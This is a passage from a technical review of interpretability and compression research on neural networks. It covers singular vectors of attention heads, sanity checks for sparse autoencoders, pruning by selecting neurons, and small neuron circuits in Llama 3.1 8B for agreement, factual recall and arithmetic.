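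Ahmad and colleagues then looked at individual directions in one head that earlier work had tied to the Jerry-and-Mary task. Its seventh direction separated names from words for actions, with average values of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for actions. The negative sign is easy to interpret here because both ends of the direction have a clear meaning. The 28th direction responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention. The first direction, which has the largest singular value, mainly marked the first token of the text, with values 20 to 25 times larger than for later tokens, so studying it alone would reveal little about the head's role in the task.

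Ahmad and colleagues tested causation by changing the strength of directions that push the output towards "he" or "she", which flipped the model's choice of pronoun every time. These directions can therefore control the answer, but a direction that feeds straight into the score for "she" would probably do so even if the model seldom relied on it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet establish each direction's causal role in the model's normal behaviour, and that they have no formal reason to assume that singular directions match meaningful operations.

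Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) give such a reason in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained it to connect two tokens when the first contained one particular feature and the second another. With 20 features in 10 dimensions, the trained head had one large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value pointed along the two features.

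Franco and colleagues also prove when this happens. If the columns of X are the first token's features, and x₁ is the feature the head has to detect, the singular vector is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁. It points in the same direction as x₁ if the features are spread evenly over all directions. Otherwise it tilts away from the features the head has to ignore. For example, if the head has to detect (1, 0) and ignore (0.6, 0.8), the singular vector is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the second feature and 37 degrees away from the first.

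The theorem covers a single pair of features. Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so they can match several features only if those features are perpendicular too, unlike the two clouds in the earlier example. The toy model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, with 20 pairs that mattered to the head. Training made the relevant features nearly perpendicular to the others, and all the relevant features lined up with singular vectors. No comparable process arranges genes to suit the SVD, so in this respect learned activations may suit singular vectors better than ordinary data do.

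Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, then a few terms of the sum should account for most of the attention. They found this in several heads of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and the concentration grew during training. It disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. In some heads the largest terms came from the smallest singular values, so keeping only the top k singular values would have discarded those terms.

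One of their measures can make the total look more concentrated in a few terms than it is. They count how few terms are needed to reach the total, and typically get between one and four, but terms can cancel. If they are 5, 3, −4 and −2, the total is 2, and the first term alone exceeds it, even though all four have a substantial effect. Their other measure compares the sizes of all the terms and would correctly give a very low concentration for this example. They used this second measure for the rotation test, so the problem with the first doesn't affect the main result.

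Franco and colleagues did not check what the singular vectors in real models mean or what changing them does. They rely on earlier studies for this, including one by Ahmad and colleagues. The evidence best supports the claim that some attention heads use a few of their singular directions at a time. It is little help in judging whether these directions are easier to interpret than neurons, which are part of the MLPs and have a different function.

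### Interpretable scores from random parts

An interpretability score is useful for comparing bases only if it is low for directions that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some of their parts held at or near random values. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each atom is active, and a decoder, which holds the atoms themselves. They built three baselines:

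| Version of the SAE | What is random | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each atom stays within a cosine of 0.8 of a random vector | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | The atoms | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | The directions that decide when each atom is active | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The activations came from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model. The variance-explained column uses JumpReLU SAEs, and the causal-editing column uses BatchTopK SAEs. In causal editing, the experimenter might, for example, replace some of the atoms' activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

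The main results compare the soft-frozen version with full training. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.87 and full training scored 0.90. In this test, a language model described each atom and then used the description to sort 100 texts into those that activated the atom and those that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On sparse probing, which tests how well a single atom predicts a concept such as positive sentiment, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

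Training can still substantially change "soft-frozen" atoms, so they are less random than the name suggests. With a cosine of 0.8, an atom can consist of 0.8 times its random starting vector plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it. The atom can then have a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction that training discovers, whereas two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The near-tie shows that these scores change little when a random vector makes up most of each atom, but learning may still be useful.

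The fully frozen versions are the harder test. They differ from trained SAEs by about 0.1 or more on causal editing, but hardly at all on sparse probing. At one sparsity level, the frozen-decoder version matched the trained SAE's probing score of 0.70, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's size explains much of this. With 73,728 atoms, some will match almost any concept by chance. Such matches are less likely in a layer with a few thousand neurons, so comparing the best unit from each basis favours the larger basis.

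The frozen encoder most closely resembles the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues. Each of its atoms becomes active when the input points far enough along a random direction, and training adjusts only how far that is. About 30% of these atoms scored above 0.7 for interpretability. So random directions in a language model can have top inputs that are easy to describe, as they seemed to in the early vision networks, but most don't score well.

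*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores fail to separate trained transformers from randomly initialised ones. One likely reason is that a random network's activations still depend on the words in the text, and a unit that responds to a particular word is easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing.

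Good reconstruction is not a reliable guide either. In a test with artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

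A small difference in automated scores is therefore weak evidence that one basis is more interpretable than another. If SAE features scored 0.90 and neurons 0.87, the gap would be no larger than the one between trained atoms and mostly random ones. A useful control is to rotate the basis and score it again, as Bau and colleagues did with neurons and Franco and colleagues did with singular vectors. The rotated basis has the same number of directions and contains the same information, so any drop in the score must come from the choice of directions. Both groups found a clear drop, which is better evidence that neurons and singular vectors are interpretable than a high score alone.

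## Can a few neurons reproduce a whole layer?

In some small image classifiers, a fifth of a layer's neurons can replace the whole layer with almost no loss of accuracy. In large language models, a much smaller share of the neurons can be removed before accuracy suffers. Engineers study this because a network with fewer neurons runs faster and uses less memory, whether or not anyone understands the neurons that remain. Removing neurons from a trained network in this way is a form of pruning. It is the best-established use of column selection in neural networks, but it tests only whether a few columns can reproduce the table.

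### Folding removed neurons into the next layer

Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, start from a network with one hidden layer. If X holds the inputs, one per row, and g is the nonlinearity, the network computes

g(XW₁)W₂

where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden neurons and W₂ the weights out of them. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on some unlabelled inputs and record the hidden activations, A = g(XW₁).
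2. Use pivoted QR to find an interpolative decomposition A ≈ CT, where C holds the columns of k selected neurons and T the weights that rebuild every column from them.
3. Delete the other neurons' columns from W₁. Because g acts on each neuron separately, the selected neurons still produce exactly C.
4. Replace W₂ with TW₂. The next layer used to receive AW₂, and it now receives C(TW₂), which is nearly the same.

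The result is an ordinary network with k hidden neurons and no extra layer.

For example, suppose the inputs are pairs (a, b) and the three hidden neurons compute ReLU(a), ReLU(b) and ReLU(a + b). On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), their activations match the earlier three-neuron table. Pivoted QR can pick neurons 3 and 1, and neuron 2's activation on each input is then neuron 3's minus neuron 1's. If the outgoing weights are 5, 1 and 0, we can remove neuron 2 by changing neuron 1's weight to 5 − 1 = 4 and neuron 3's to 0 + 1 = 1. The outputs on the two inputs remain 5 and 1.

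The replacement is exact whenever neither a nor b is negative, but not in general. On the input (2, −1), the full network gives 10 and the smaller one gives 9, because neuron 2 outputs 0 but its reconstruction from the other two neurons is −1.

### Why singular vectors can't take the neurons' place

The SVD would reproduce A at least as accurately, but it doesn't give a smaller layer. A selected neuron has its own incoming weights, so the network can keep computing its column. A singular vector gives a mixture of activations that have already passed through the nonlinearity, and usually no single neuron computes this mixture.

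In the example, the first singular vector weights the neurons in the proportions 1, 1 and 2, so the mixture is ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + 2ReLU(a + b). No single ReLU neuron without a bias computes this mixture. To match its value of 3 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the neuron would have to be ReLU(3a + 3b), which gives 0 on (1, −1), where the mixture gives 1.

We could still compute all the original neurons, project their activations onto the top k singular vectors and pass on only those k numbers. Offergeld, Chidiac and colleagues point out in *Subspace Node Pruning* (2024) that this lowers the rank of the weight matrix but removes no neurons. The residual stream doesn't have this problem because no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one at a time, so Ashkboos and colleagues could delete principal components there.

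### Results on small networks and image classifiers

Chee and colleagues first tried their method on an artificial task that four neurons can solve. The inputs were points on a circle, and each point's label depended on which side of two random lines it lay. They trained a network with 5,000 hidden neurons and kept 12 of them. The pruned network had a test loss of 0.03778, compared with 0.03779 for the full network. Magnitude pruning, which keeps the neurons with the largest weights, gave a loss of 0.33 with 12 neurons, because it kept duplicates.

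Each channel in an image classifier applies one small filter at every position in the image. Chee and colleagues treat a channel as a column, with one row for each position in each image, and then proceed as before. They report savings in computation rather than a share of channels. A weight matrix between two pruned layers shrinks in both directions, so if every layer shrinks equally, halving the computation means keeping about 71% of the channels. But the method shrinks some layers more than others, with larger cuts where they save the most computation for the least error.

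The method removed the largest share of computation, 95%, from a network that predicts how strongly small molecules bind to proteins. This required no retraining and did not significantly change accuracy. On VGG-16, an image classifier, the method removed half the computation. After 60 passes of retraining, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images was 93.3%, compared with 93.6% for the original.

A smaller network can match the original's accuracy without computing the same function, so Chee and colleagues counted how often the two networks gave the same answer, right or wrong. Their pruned VGG-16 agreed with the original on 97.3% of test images, while a second VGG-16 trained independently from scratch agreed with it on 93.0%. Magnitude pruning followed by 200 passes of retraining reached 93.6% accuracy but only 93.2% agreement, so retraining had in effect produced a new network. This matters to anyone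 studying the smaller network to learn about the original.

*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) uses column selection to shrink networks so that they are easier to verify. Verification aims to prove facts about a network, such as that small changes to an image can't change its label. The method replaces neurons with linear combinations of others in the same layer. Its greedy version starts with all the neurons and repeatedly removes whichever one, in any layer, adds the least error when removed. A much faster version keeps the neurons whose activations vary the most.

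With the faster rule, four-layer networks trained on handwritten digits could lose 80% of their neurons without a significant drop in accuracy, provided they had at least 400 neurons per layer. Linear combinations also beat an older method that grouped similar neurons and kept one from each group. Accuracy did not stay level on CIFAR-10, which is harder for these simple networks. Chau and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' size and lower accuracy.

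### Removing many neurons at once

If two neurons are identical, removing either one does no harm, because its outgoing weight can be added to the other's. Removing both may do a lot of harm, but a method that scores each neuron separately and adds up the scores would remove both.

Offergeld and colleagues solve this by putting the neurons in order and subtracting from each column whatever the earlier neurons can reproduce. The remainders are perpendicular, so the loss from removing the last few neurons is exactly the sum of their separate losses. Each remainder depends only on its own neuron and earlier ones, so dropping the last remainder removes an actual neuron. The calculation resembles pivoted QR, except that the order is fixed in advance.

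To find a good order, they score each neuron by the part of its activity that all the others together can't reproduce. If C = AᵀA, the squared length of this part is

1 / (C⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

and the score multiplies it by a measure of how sensitive the network is to that neuron. Both of the identical neurons score about zero, so they come last. The subtraction then gives the first of them its proper cost, but neurons that would be cheaper to remove may stand ahead of it. Pruning in several rounds, with new scores each time, reduces this problem.

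Offergeld and colleagues compared their method with LLM Surgeon on the language model Llama-2 7B. LLM Surgeon uses the same order and the same correction to the remaining weights, but it estimates the increase in loss from each removal separately and adds these estimates up. The full model has a perplexity of 5.12 (lower is better). After removing 10% of the parameters in one round, Offergeld and colleagues' method gave 5.89 and LLM Surgeon 7,237. With five rounds, LLM Surgeon was slightly better, at 5.27 against 5.49. These runs also zeroed coordinates of the residual stream and parts of attention, so they don't measure the redundancy of MLP neurons alone.

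Flynn, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *STAT*, extend the method of Chee and colleagues to transformers. An MLP layer of Llama-2 7B has 11,008 neurons, too many to handle conveniently in one QR calculation, so they divide the neurons into groups and select within each. The folding step also works in a gated MLP, because each hidden activation depends only on that neuron's own gate and value. To remove whole attention heads, they join each head's outputs into one long column, choose heads with pivoted QR, and then refit the weights for each output of the remaining heads.

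Flynn and colleagues used 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each to cut Llama-2 7B from 6.74 to 6.30 billion parameters, which raised its perplexity to 5.62. At 5.87 billion parameters, its perplexity was 6.43. The compression took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They report that LLM Surgeon performs better at a given size but needed 17 hours on four larger GPUs.

The table collects results from these studies. The second column mixes three measures, so its percentages aren't directly comparable.

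| Network | Kept | Before → after | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, 5,000 neurons (Chee and colleagues) | 0.24% of neurons | Loss 0.0378 → 0.0378 | None |
| Digit classifiers, 400 or more neurons per layer (Chau and colleagues) | 20% of neurons | No significant loss of accuracy | None |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (Chee and colleagues) | 50% of computation | Accuracy 93.6% → 93.3% | 60 passes |
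| VGG-16 on ImageNet (Chee and colleagues) | 75% of computation | Accuracy about 71.5% → 68.0% | None |
| Llama-2 7B (Flynn and colleagues) | 87% of parameters | Perplexity 5.12 → 6.43 | None |
| Llama-2 7B, 40 rounds (Offergeld and colleagues) | 50% of parameters | Perplexity 5.12 → 14.88 | None |

The drop from the top of the table to the bottom is partly due to differences in the metrics and tasks. A classifier's accuracy changes only when its first choice changes, while perplexity changes with every shift in the predicted probabilities. Chau and colleagues note that people often train networks far larger than a simple task requires. Predicting text probably leaves fewer neurons unused than recognising digits does.

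### How much the guarantees promise

Each of these groups has theory to support its method, but the guarantees are much weaker than the results. For one hidden layer, Chee and colleagues prove that

E_small ≤ (√E_full + √D)²

where E is a network's average squared error on new data and D is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. If the full network's error is 0.04 and D is 0.0025, the smaller network's error is at most 0.0625. The difficulty lies in bounding D on new data. One part of the bound shrinks as the interpolative decomposition becomes more accurate. The other shrinks with the number of inputs but grows with the number of incoming weights. For a 4,096-neuron network on small clothing images, there were about 3.2 million such weights and only 10,000 images for choosing neurons, so the bound has no practical value. Chee and colleagues themselves consider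 this part loose.

El Halabi and colleagues, who select neurons to preserve the next layer's input, prove that greedy selection leaves a squared error of at most

e^(−γk/n) ‖AW‖²

when it keeps k of n neurons. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the neurons' contributions overlap less. Even with γ = 1, the bound allows 61% of the squared size to remain unexplained with half the neurons. With all the neurons it still allows 37%, although the true error is then zero. Their formula for γ guarantees a positive value only if the columns are sufficiently independent, and in some convolutional layers this held for no more than 1% of the channels. The guarantee is therefore weakest in layers with a lot of redundancy, although the method still performed well there.

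Verification needs a bound on the worst case. The one that Chau and colleagues derive is

b(1 − aᴸ⁻¹)/(1 − a)

for a network with L layers, where b grows with the largest error in any replaced neuron and a with the size of the weights. If a is 3 and there are five layers, the bound is 40 times b. It also covers only the inputs on which someone has checked the replacement errors. A proof about the smaller network thus doesn't yet carry over to every input of the original, though the errors in practice were far below the bound.

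### Many sets of neurons work about equally well

Chau and colleagues found that the rule that keeps the neurons with the most variable activations was only a little less accurate than greedy removal on two image collections and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, even though it does not account for duplicate neurons. On one digit classifier, it took about 1 second on average, while greedy removal took 47.

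El Halabi and colleagues found something similar when they refitted the next layer's weights in the same way for every selection method. They used only 512 images, about 1% of the training data. Their own method still performed best on LeNet, a small digit classifier. On two larger classifiers, ResNet56 and VGG11, simple scores based on weight size, or on activations multiplied by gradients, performed nearly as well at most levels of compression. Refitting the weights seems to account for much of the performance, and the exact choice of neurons often matters less.

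This helps with compression but makes interpretation harder because, as with the yeast profiles, a neuron's inclusion in one workable set is weak evidence that it has a special role.

Refitting also changes how the next layer uses the remaining neurons. In the example with ReLU(a), ReLU(b) and ReLU(a + b), the next layer originally ignored neuron 3. After pruning, neuron 3 has a weight of 1 because it helps to replace neuron 2. A researcher who studied only the smaller network could correctly conclude that neuron 3 affects its output, but neuron 3 doesn't affect the output of the original network.

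The redundancy also depends on the data. A matrix of activations on 100 inputs has rank at most 100, so 100 well-chosen neurons reproduce all the others exactly on those inputs, even in an untrained network. Tests on new inputs are needed to show whether the relations hold more widely. Chee and colleagues ran a harder version of this test, leaving one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes out of the data used to choose neurons. When they cut half the computation without retraining, accuracy on the missing class fell by only a few percentage points. After magnitude pruning it fell almost to zero, and retraining without that class didn't restore it.

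Many neurons are therefore linearly redundant on familiar kinds of input, which supports the premise that a few columns can reproduce a layer. But people may still be unable to understand those columns. Chau and colleagues describe smaller networks as more understandable, but their experiments measure accuracy, running time and error. The closest thing to evidence is the circle task, where the 12 selected neurons resembled a nearly minimal solution that Chee and colleagues had worked out by hand, but that task has only two input dimensions and a known answer.

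Choosing neurons by reconstruction error may even favour ones that are hard to interpret, because a neuron that overlaps with several others helps to reconstruct them. In the three-neuron table, pivoted QR picks neuron 3 first. This neuron responds to both inputs, so it would be the only polysemantic neuron in the layer if those inputs were unrelated.

### Columns of weights

*CURing Large Models* also keeps actual columns and rows, but it takes them from weight matrices instead of activations, to compress the model. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product CUR in layers that change the residual stream's direction only slightly. To choose the columns and rows, it multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it acts on, then applies DEIM to the resulting matrix. The method cut Llama 3.1-8B by 9%, to 7.32 billion parameters, in 129 seconds.

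The compression keeps every neuron. One of the compressed matrices produces the gates of an MLP, and each of its columns holds one neuron's gate weights. After compression, the model computes the gate inputs of the selected neurons and multiplies them by UR to approximate the gate inputs of all the neurons. This works because the multiplication happens before the nonlinearity, so singular vectors could replace the selected columns here.

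*CURing Large Models* gives interpretability as one reason for using CUR, arguing that other decompositions replace the original weights with entirely new parameters, which can make a matrix harder to explain. With CUR, a researcher can trace each column of C to a particular neuron, but still has to find out what that neuron responds to. The rows of R are harder to use because each belongs to a coordinate of the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary.

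## Can a few neurons account for a model's behaviour?

A few neurons can account for some narrow behaviours. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons are enough to make a verb agree with its subject, and six neurons largely determine whether the word after "an" begins with a vowel. On ordinary text, however, the groups of neurons that researchers have found so far explain part of the model's prediction on only about one prompt in ten.

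These studies select neurons by their effect on the model's output. The pruning methods in the previous section mostly selected neurons that could reproduce the rest of a layer, and the two criteria can yield different neurons.

### Large activations and large effects

Suppose that a model has to continue a sentence with "is" or "are", and that two neurons have these activations:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
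|---|---|---|
| "The parent" | 10 | 0 |
| "The parents" | 10 | 1 |

If we can keep only one column, neuron 1 gives a much lower squared error, 0.5 out of 201 compared with 100 for neuron 2. But suppose the later layers compute a score for "are" over "is" as 4 times neuron 2 minus 0.2 times neuron 1, which gives −2 for the singular and +2 for the plural. Replacing neuron 1 with its average changes nothing, because it is always 10. Replacing neuron 2 with its average makes both scores zero, so the score no longer distinguishes singular from plural.

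El Halabi and colleagues measured the error in the next layer's input, which reduces this problem but covers only one layer ahead. Their measure also includes errors in everything the next layer receives, even information unrelated to verbs.

The criteria also treat duplicates differently. If two neurons are identical, pruning can remove one and adjust the other's outgoing weight to compensate. A researcher looking for a circuit wants to explain the original model, so they leave its weights unchanged and need both neurons in the circuit.

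### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues tested circuits of this kind on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates. The simplest is a noun phrase such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are". The others add a relative clause or a phrase with a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have". They paired each sentence with a version whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. For each template, they used 300 pairs to select neurons and 40 others to test them.

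Their measure of behaviour, m, is the difference between the logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens) of the correct verb form and the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they replace every unit outside it with its average activation and recompute m. Faithfulness compares the result with the full model M and with a model in which every unit is ablated, written ∅:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

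Completeness is the same formula applied with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness is good, despite the name. For example, suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with every unit ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the rest of the model alone gives 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

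Completeness helps detect backup neurons. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the right verb, a circuit that contains only one group may have a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness will also be close to 1, because the other group still produces the right verb when the circuit is ablated.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

Ablating every possible set of neurons is infeasible when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Arora and colleagues instead estimate each neuron's contribution to m, keep the k neurons with the highest scores, and repeat the test for different values of k.

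The obvious estimate of a neuron's effect on m multiplies the change in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes with the activation. This fails when the effect levels off. Suppose m rises one for one with the activation up to 1 and then stays flat. If the activation is 0 for the singular sentence and 2 for the plural one, the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero, even though the change in activation raises m by 1.

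Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the way from one activation to the other:

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × (average of ∂m/∂v between v(x′) and v(x))

v(x) is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and v(x′) is its activation on the partner sentence. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the rest, which gives the correct score of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Arora and colleagues approximated the average with ten steps, each requiring a separate backward pass through the network. Earlier work had found the method noisy in deep networks.

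RelP needs only one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues published it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues say they developed it at about the same time. It replaces the network's nonlinear parts with linear ones that give the same result on the current input. For instance, the nonlinearity SiLU multiplies its input z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, and multiplying it by z gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP treats the factor as a fixed 0.88, so it credits z with 1.76, which equals the output. It also holds constant the attention weights and the number by which RMSNorm divides each activation.

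Gated MLPs need one more correction, because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the gate is 2 and the value is 3, the product is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for the gate and 3 × 2 for the value, a total credit of 12. RelP halves the gradients, so the total is 6. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule the credits add up properly from layer to layer. They use the linear version only to score neurons, and run every ablation test on the original model.

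### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Earlier comparisons had suggested that neurons make much larger circuits than SAE features do. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with two changes.

The first change was to use the MLP's hidden activations, which have a privileged basis, instead of the coordinates of its output. With integrated gradients, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. This may be because the hidden activations had more extreme attribution scores, so a few of them added up to a large share of the effect, and because high-scoring neurons came from many layers, while high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

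Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the rest of the gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and Arora and colleagues count each neuron separately at every token.

RelP seems to help most with small units. On a benchmark for finding circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs, it did about as well on average as the best older method, which also needs only one backward pass.

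Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison of bases on two models from another family, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, hidden activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did, so their advantage is not limited to Llama. In both models, neurons came close to SAE features, and using a wider SAE with 65,000 atoms made little difference in Gemma-2-2B.

All of this evidence comes from very regular sentences. In the template with "The secretaries near the cars", the subject is always the second token, so a circuit can include a neuron at that position and ignore it elsewhere. The 40 test pairs follow the same template, so they don't test whether the circuit would still work if the sentences were reworded. Arora and colleagues also scored neurons without using the partner sentences, and hidden activations again gave the smallest circuits. Not needing partner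 sentences makes the method easier to apply to real text, but this experiment still used templated sentences.

The test also ablates only the units under study. When those are MLP neurons, attention heads still move information from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. The 200 neurons therefore account for the MLPs' part in subject-verb agreement, but not the attention heads' part.

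### From Dallas to Austin

People may not be able to understand a circuit even if it is small. To test whether they can, Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already traced this reasoning in another model with transcoder features.

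For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens. They left out 12 neurons that turned up in every circuit they traced, whatever the task. This gave 257 neurons. Using automatically generated descriptions, they picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, which matched the categories in the transcoder study:

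| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

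The result for this neuron is more convincing than the group results because it holds across many questions. The group results come from one question, and Arora and colleagues chose the neurons and the multiplier for each group by hand. They don't explain what the other 234 neurons do. Some may support the same steps, and others may have nothing to do with geography.

Circuits like this one are too large to read, and Arora and colleagues list this first among their method's limitations. Including the connections between neurons makes them even harder to read. For subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to reach 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues call for better ways to group and describe neurons, and say that their follow-up system automates much of this work.

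Neuron descriptions are a weak point because they summarise the texts on which a neuron is active, which may not reveal what it does in a given task. Arora and colleagues tested the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found, for every digit, at least one neuron whose scores depended on whether the sum ended in that digit. One neuron's scores separated sums ending in 7 from the others almost perfectly, but its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents. A reader relying on the descriptions would probably not have connected most of these neurons with arithmetic.

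### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked out what the neurons compute together when Llama 3.1 8B answers arithmetic questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then turns 14 into February. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

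Feucht and colleagues started with directions instead of neurons. They used distributed alignment search to train a small set of directions in the residual stream to carry the answer. The training replaces one prompt's activation along these directions with another prompt's, and rewards a change in the model's answer that matches the swap. After layer 18, the directions held the sum. When they moved the activation along these directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

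They then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to these directions. If dᵢ is the vector that neuron i adds to the residual stream, its score is

ω = (length of the part of dᵢ within the learned directions) / (length of dᵢ)

With 16 learned directions and 4,096 dimensions, a random vector would score about 0.06. Feucht and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed it for addition. These 28 included all the neurons that passed for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that passed for hours.

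The table shows the model's accuracy with these neurons set to zero, and its accuracy with all the other MLP neurons in layer 18 set to zero instead. The questions about months, weekdays and hours cover at most one full cycle.

| Task | Full model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
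| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

In this layer, 28 neurons (0.2%) account for most of the layer's contribution to accuracy. However, both tests left the other layers intact, and removing the 28 neurons still left accuracy well above chance, so the model can reach some of the answers without them.

The 28 neurons fall into six groups, whose activations repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 as the sum grows. Each group writes to its own plane in the residual stream. In the plane for period T, the sum n corresponds to the angle 360° × n/T. For 18 + 4 = 22, this gives 144 degrees in the plane for period 5 and 72 degrees in the plane for period 10, after removing full turns. Each neuron adds its own arrow to the plane, with a length that depends on its activation, and together the arrows point roughly at the angle for n, so no single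 neuron has to represent the sum.

The group with period 2 contains two neurons. One is active when the sum is odd, and the other when the model adds two even numbers. Setting only these two to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

This explanation needs both neurons and mixtures. The neurons show where the model does the addition, but most of them can be interpreted only as part of a group. The group's output is an angle in a plane that no single coordinate of the residual stream matches. Feucht and colleagues also needed learned directions to find the neurons.

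Their account is incomplete. When they kept only the 28 neurons, most of the new errors involved large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. They also don't explain how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model.

### Neuron groups from ten million prompts

In all these studies, researchers picked a task and then looked for its neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, worked in the other direction. They looked for neurons that repeatedly matter together in ordinary text, and only then asked what those neurons do. Their method has three steps:

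1. Run Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, score every MLP neuron by its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction, ignoring signs. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. Build a graph that connects two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
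3. Use the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in graphs, to divide the neurons into communities. Repeat this at six levels of detail and keep the communities with up to 128 neurons.

The second step needs to compare against how often each neuron appears separately because some neurons appear in many lists. If two neurons each appear for 1% of the prompts, they will appear together about 1,000 times by chance. Shilov and colleagues require a count at least eight standard deviations above chance, or about 1,250 in this example. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, each of which appeared for more than 20% of the prompts.

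They checked the scoring on the arithmetic prompts of Feucht and colleagues. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons, and 14 of the 15 that passed the threshold for weekdays. Forty random neurons would include 0.08 of the 28 on average. The agreement is reassuring because one method relies on gradients and the other on learned directions.

Neurons that appear together need not do anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested each community on new prompts. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

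D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after the ablation. If the model was certain of a token and the ablation lowers its probability to 50%, the divergence is 0.69. If the probability falls only to 82%, it is 0.2. A community explains a prompt within a set of layers if it passes three tests:

1. Setting the community's neurons in those layers to zero changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
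2. Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, changes it by at most 0.2.
3. Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, changes it by at least 0.7.

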